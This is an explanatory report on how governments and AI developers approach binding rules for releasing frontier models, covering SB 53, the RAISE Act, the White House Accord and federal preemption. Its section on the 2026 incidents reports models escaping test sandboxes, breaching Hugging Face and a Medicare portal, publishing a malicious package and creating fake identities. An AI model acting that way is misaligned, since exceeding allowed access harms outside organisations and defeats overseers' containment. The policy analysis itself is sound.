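# Where governments and AI developers stand on binding rules for releasing frontier AI models

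## Frontier models, their release and the kinds of rule that can govern it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means the same model can write software, answer medical questions or translate a contract. It can also carry out long tasks by itself when connected to other programs, and is then called an agent. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and several firms in China. Governments and these companies disagree about how far the law should control the release of a new model and what should happen to a company that ignores the rules.

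The most capable models change every few months, so a law needs a fixed test for which models it covers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, uses computing power and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face the heaviest duties. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower than California's.

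The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, long before anyone can test what the finished model can do. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more out of each operation. California's legislators acknowledged this weakness in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and their act requires a state department to review the definitions every year. Australian government documents define frontier AI without numbers, as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). That wording will not go out of date, but a company could have trouble telling whether it covers its next model.

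### Release and internal use

Releasing, or deploying, a model means making it available outside the company that built it. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software, unless the third party has access mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

Most leading American companies release their best models as a service. The model stays on computers the company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Other developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

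Suppose a developer learns, a week after release, that its model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. If the company runs the model as a service, it can block those requests within hours or switch the model off. If the weights are public, it can post a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. A rule aimed at the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to apply before release to be useful, while an authority can still order changes to a service afterwards.

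A rule that applies only at release does not cover a developer's internal use of its models. A company typically has a working model for weeks or months before releasing it, and some models are never released. Staff use these models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. California's SB 53 partly covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and the act gives no official the power to halt internal use.

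### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A joint declaration, in which governments, sometimes with companies, state what they want, has the least legal force. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 22 September 2026. They asked for mandatory testing before release. No court or agency can enforce the Call, and a government that signs and then does nothing risks only embarrassment. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign.

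A voluntary commitment is a promise that companies make themselves. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The phrase is accurate, since no authority can enforce the accord as such. A company that breaks the commitment faces bad publicity, an annoyed White House and perhaps a stricter law later.

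A code of practice tied to a law falls between a voluntary promise and a statute. The European Union published one in 2025 to accompany its AI Act. Companies can decline to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to them. The code gives them a recognised way to show the European Commission that they comply. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, while a company that departs from the code loses only this way of showing compliance.

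The law begins to bind developers directly with a reporting duty, though it requires only that they disclose information. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does about them. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

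The strongest clause of SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, even though the company wrote it and may revise it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching this requirement by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", which makes the framework hard for a prosecutor to use.

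Mandatory testing requires a developer to examine its model or let someone else examine it. The EU's AI Act already requires evaluations of the most powerful models. Australia plans to use outside testers. Its AI Safety Institute would assess models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not yet said how large the penalties would be. Unless the law also restricts release after a bad result, a company could run every test, publish alarming findings and release the model anyway.

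A release gate, or licence, bars a developer from releasing a model until a named body has cleared it or it has passed a named test. Officials therefore don't have to step in to stop a release, as they do under a testing duty, and releasing without clearance is an offence even if the model never harms anyone. China comes closest to this system. It requires providers of most public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and its regulators can order a service to suspend operation. A gate delays releases and relies heavily on officials who can judge a frontier model competently.

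### Aims, timing and legal force

Governments and AI developers disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding, what they should achieve and when in a model's life cycle they should apply.

SB 53 has a narrow aim. It defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control. The leaders behind the Call for Control also want to keep AI from widening the divide between nations. Rules also differ in timing and can apply during training, during internal use, at release, or only after something has gone wrong.

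A government's or company's position on one of these matters does not determine its position on the others. For example, a company can support binding law but only for mass-casualty risks, and a government that wants tests before every release can accept a promise from companies to run them.

### The incidents of 2026

For years, much of this argument rested on forecasts of what models might do. In 2026, companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

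The first case to cause wide alarm involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) called the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world. By that account, an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards drove most of the activity. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered.

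Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth, from January 2026, was discovered in August while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the test instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real.

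In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, but in September it called them serious and wrote that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe, which suggests that such testing may not be enough to establish that a model is safe. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

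On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations. Cai described an agent that created fake online identities in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Mythos 5 had internet access by design in its case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

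The Australian case was the last to become public, although it happened before the Hugging Face breach. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, which noticed the message the next day. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

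Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September. He later called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach occurred during training and involved an internal-only model without the safeguards of its public products.

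The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all took place in training or testing rather than in customers' use of a released product, so a release gate would not have governed what the models did. It is unclear whether a reporting duty like California's would have covered the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the breach would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If it had counted, the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email would have been nearly twice the time California allows, and the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

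People who doubt the need for new law can point out that Anthropic's four incidents look like failures of ordinary security. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. But existing law may not be enough. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law, and Albanese's government has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform.

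### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- 15 August 2023: China's rules for public generative AI services take effect.
- 1 November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 21 May 2024: AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
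- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- June 2025: The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report.
- 10 July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
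- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses its models' part in the Hugging Face breach.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses the first three of its four incidents.
- 4 August 2026: The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by models in its own tests.
- 22 September 2026: National leaders and the European Commission issue the Call for Control.
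- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.
- 10 November 2026: Australia announces plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties.
- 23 November 2026: The Australian government releases its correspondence about the Medicare breach.

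## The White House: voluntary commitments and company self-policing

The Trump administration wants the companies that build frontier models to police themselves. The White House would set expectations, and existing agencies would pursue anyone who does harm. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

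The administration began by removing rules. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, says it rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and turned the government's AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses more on security than on safety. Trump gives the reason in the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where he calls it a national security imperative for the country to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The measures in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* include removing regulations, tying federal funding to each state's AI climate and reviewing actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The plan also backs research on evaluating models and on biosecurity.

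In 2026 the administration added some optional federal review. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, created what Liu calls the first federal review framework for frontier models. At the start of August, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Their complaint about this voluntary scheme resembles a common argument against AI statutes, that regulation favours large incumbents.

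### The case for self-policing

Part of the case for self-policing is that developers already have the staff, computing power and access to examine a new model, while a government inspector would need years to build up the same. Trump told reporters on 29 September that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen. The vice president said that day that he preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

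Events in 2026 give this argument mixed support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, and Anthropic found its fourth incident in its own records. But OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Duball writes that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

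Opponents of regulation also argue that statutes become outdated as technology changes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had argued in the Washington Examiner in May against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. He added that an administration that tightens its rules now will probably tighten them again with each more powerful model. A legislature can reduce the risk of outdated rules by writing general duties and leaving the details to an agency, or by ordering regular reviews, as California did. That gives officials more discretion, which opponents of regulation also dislike.

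The administration is open to some kinds of regulation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, favours a sector-by-sector approach, MeriTalk reported from the New Delhi AI summit. A health regulator would deal with AI in medicine, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This works reasonably well for products with a known use. It is harder to say which sector's regulator should watch a general-purpose model during training, when it has no customers yet.

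Another argument for the accord is that Trump can get promises from six American companies now, while an international agreement could take years and would mean little without China. The companies signed the accord a week after the Call for Control, whose signatories want mandatory testing under such an agreement. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But a government can collect promises at home while it negotiates abroad, so acting now doesn't require giving up on an international agreement.

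### Competition with China

The administration's most influential argument against binding rules is that they would delay releases and take up engineers' time, allowing Chinese developers to catch up. The United States would then lose the military and economic advantages of having the best models.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. A licence that took half a year to obtain could use up that lead, at least among models on the market. A two-week test would use up little of it, and a duty to publish a safety framework, like the one in California's SB 53, need not delay a release at all. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a slow approval process but a weak one against reporting duties or quick tests, although the administration opposes federal legislation in general.

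A delay at release would also let American companies keep using their models internally, so they would lose sales before they lost their technical lead. Chinese developers already have to pass a security assessment before most public launches in China.

It is also unclear why a voluntary accord should be faster than a law with the same content. If the six companies carried out everything they signed, they would pay for the same staff, audits and controls as they would under the law. They would save time if they did less than they promised, or if they could adjust their controls more easily than Congress could amend an act, which is an advantage when models change every few months.

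The short lead is also a reason to seek an agreement with Beijing. An American company that slows down alone risks being overtaken, so it has much to gain if Chinese companies slow down too, and only such an agreement could secure that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, still speaks in terms of a race. He said after the White House meeting that the companies must work together to "win safely".

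### The text of the accord

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The commitments take up one page, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts a second page for the signatures. Besides Trump, the signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI
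- Elon Musk for xAI (the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, instead)
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia, best known as a maker of AI chips

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which covers only the six developers that did. A statute would cover every developer that met its definition, including one founded next year.

The accord's opening makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models also commit to setting up "four layers of controls and audits".

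The first layer is internal controls. Companies must monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" (alignment is how far a model behaves as its developer intends). The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's incidents. Because the clause covers training, it applies to events like the Medicare breach. However, it sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop, and each company decides which controls count as "robust".

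The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. Companies promise to "empower" this team, which may be the most useful promise in the accord given the reports that OpenAI ignored warnings. But the accord does not specify the team's powers, so a company could let it halt a training run or only let it write memos.

For the third layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

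The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure the company deals with any issues. This lets worried employees raise concerns without going through the chief executive. If the founder controls most of the votes, directors may still find it hard to overrule him.

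Banks organise their risk control similarly, with one group running the controls, others checking them and a board committee above them. But banks also have a government supervisor who can inspect the results and order changes, while the accord has no equivalent.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and commit to them in the meantime. The provision sets no date or condition for a law, and those involved read it differently. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", a phrase Zuckerberg also used. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

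In the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation. Londoño opposes rigid rules but still thought the accord left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution". Courts apply a constitution, and nobody has the task of applying this document.

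The accord can affect companies' behaviour even though nobody enforces it. Six executives signed it, so a company that abandoned it would personally embarrass its leader, and employees can quote it to their managers. Companies that want federal contracts have the most reason to avoid displeasing the president, although this pressure depends on what he cares about that month.

Critics consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers would reduce the risks to Americans. In his view, the public bears the consequences of the risks companies take, even when those companies make promises.

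The administration replies that other laws already provide penalties. Trump said of models that do harm, "I believe we are going to nab them", and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it.

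Private lawsuits are another possible penalty. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs rely on the state's computer fraud law and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, even without a new statute. The outcome is hard to predict, and Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts also act after the damage is done, which may be good enough for a stolen database but offers little protection against the mass-casualty events that frontier safety rules aim to prevent.

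### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates. The administration assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). None of the accord's four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, so the task force was already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

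On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House statement:

| Layer of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
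| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make part of the accord easy to check. Journalists can find out whether a company has an auditor on 1 January by asking for the name. The quality of the work is harder to judge because the minimum standards are the companies' own internal ones. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting.

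The statement also left the scope of the controls open. Companies are to monitor the alignment of their models around "critical areas", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has yet fully defined those areas, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). As of 6 December the pledges remained voluntary, and the companies had not agreed to a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

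### Who audits, and who can stop a release

The pact names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out, and it does not define independence. Each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the audit. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income, or hopes for another contract, has a reason to be lenient.

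Defenders can answer that companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, and that few outside groups yet know how to examine a frontier model. A strict definition written now might exclude most of the competent groups, and the regular meetings on standards could settle the definition later. The comparison with accounting is limited, because the law there restricts an auditor's other ties to its client and a public body inspects the auditors. Trump's remark about complexity also weakens the defenders' case, because if outsiders find it very hard to get into these models, so will hired auditors, as much as government inspectors.

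The auditor's assignment is a bigger weakness than the choice of auditor. An auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" can approve a weak control because it works as the company designed it. The December timetable adds to the problem by requiring companies to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. But the White House used broader wording in December, when it spoke of an auditor to "monitor model safety". If the contracts follow that wording, auditors could examine the models as well as the paperwork.

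The accord also does not commit companies to delaying a model's release until they have fixed the issues they find, although they do promise to fix them. By contrast, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

Supporters of the accord can fairly reply that controls during training might have prevented the break-ins of 2026, while a release gate would not. That is a good defense of the first layer, but it does not address a model that behaves properly in the laboratory and then gives a customer real help with a weapon. The administration has only voluntary testing for that danger, and the public cannot yet see what the August framework covers. Londoño, quoted in Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone*, complained that the White House seemed to have overlooked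 what the framework was meant to achieve. Until officials settle what it is for, a developer cannot know which test result should make it delay a release.

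## Congress and the American states: bills that would bind and laws that do

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding American rules on them come from the states. Party control explains part of this. Democrats hold the legislature and the governor's office in California and New York, while a federal act needs both houses of Congress and, in practice, the signature of a president who doesn't want new safety rules. The other obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal act should replace state laws. Leading Republicans want it to, while many Democrats refuse to give up state laws for weaker federal ones.

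ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Their laws also have effects beyond their borders, because a developer that offers its model to Californians has to follow California's laws and would gain little by running a second, looser safety programme for everyone else.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

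Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Unlike SB 53, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, enacted in early 2026, removed this ban, cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million, and brought the act close to California's text.

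| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments by the day of release | A safety framework, and a report on each new model at release |
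| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The main practical difference is the time allowed for incident reports. A company that operates in both states will probably report to both within New York's 72 hours, since it would be odd to tell one state about a dangerous failure and wait another 12 days to tell the other. New York also sends the reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising large companies.

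Three million dollars is a small sum for any company with enough revenue to be covered, so neither act relies mainly on its fines. Journalists and rival companies can check what a company publishes. California also protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Governor of California, 2025). That protection may matter more than the fines, because the state otherwise learns about internal problems mostly from the company itself.

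Illinois may be the next state to enact such a law. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 to make the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### California's laws and proposals of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills as part of a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states would build a common baseline and Congress would later write it into federal law. The bills covered independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protections for children who use chatbots (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but has since pushed to toughen it.

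Newsom signed two of the four on 9 September and apparently a third on 30 September:

- **Senate Bill 813** sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **Assembly Bill 1405** requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody outside the registry may carry out an audit that state law requires for compliance.
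- **Assembly Bill 1864** requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. Its subject matches the biological screening bill that OpenAI backed.

The children's chatbot bill has little to do with how companies release frontier models.

These laws put few new duties on frontier developers. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework", so a developer need not hire a verification organisation. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and AB 1864 regulates gene suppliers. AB 1864 could still prevent harm from a frontier model, because someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot usually needs a supplier to make the material.

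The auditor registry might eventually help with a weakness in the White House Accord, which doesn't define "independent". AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that the law covers only assessments of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor hired purely to satisfy the accord may therefore fall outside it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

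Newsom then went further with an executive order in mid-September that told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The agencies' report came out on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

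*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, presents proposals for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The document justifies the proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

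If adopted in full, the recommendations would create the strictest frontier AI law in the United States, and unlike SB 53, it would cover training as well as release. Even with the shutdown power, companies would not need approval before releasing a model. The legislature still has to turn the recommendations into a bill. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

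### Preemption

Valid federal law can preempt, or override, state law because the US Constitution makes it superior. Congress can write into an act that states may not regulate a subject, or it can say nothing and leave courts to strike down state rules that conflict with federal ones. A federal agency can also preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress gave it.

The case for preemption is fairly strong for frontier models in particular. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily build separate versions for California and Texas. Complying with fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and audits would take up lawyers' time without making anyone safer, and would burden a small company more than Google. Some of the dangers, such as biological weapons, also concern national security, which is normally a federal responsibility.

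State laws on frontier AI differ little so far. The New York amendments followed California's law closely, and a company can satisfy both with much the same paperwork. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies better to the many laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical advice, where states do differ. If Congress removed state frontier rules without replacing them, developers would have no binding safety duties in the United States beyond general law.

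In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. It did not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

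Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order cannot do so. But the administration can sue states and withhold money from them, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows how such pressure can work. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a version based mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

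The FTC offered another theory on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency interprets the law, so a court would have to accept the theory before the theory could defeat a state's rules. The theory also requires a federal scheme that the state law conflicts with, which will be hard to find for frontier safety because Congress has not written one.

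On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In late November the administration's attempts to override state laws still rested on the order, the framework and the FTC's proposal, and SB 53 remained in force.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading House bill began as a bipartisan draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers would have federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight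 Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner noted that the draft would not override existing state frontier laws such as Illinois's new measure.

In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would let a federal secretary restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

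The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Anyone who violated the rules could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This would give companies some protection from improvised orders.

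This power would go further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and its fine for a single day could exceed the maximum under either. But officials would need evidence of imminent catastrophe to use it, and that would be hard to produce for a model that only its developer had examined. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on how good the bill's reporting and outside evaluation turn out to be.

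In return, Section 9 would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI, protect minors and apply general law. The word "new" suggests that SB 53 would survive. California's proposal for mandatory outside testing probably would not, because it overlaps with third-party auditing. An emergency shutdown power might fall outside the three areas.

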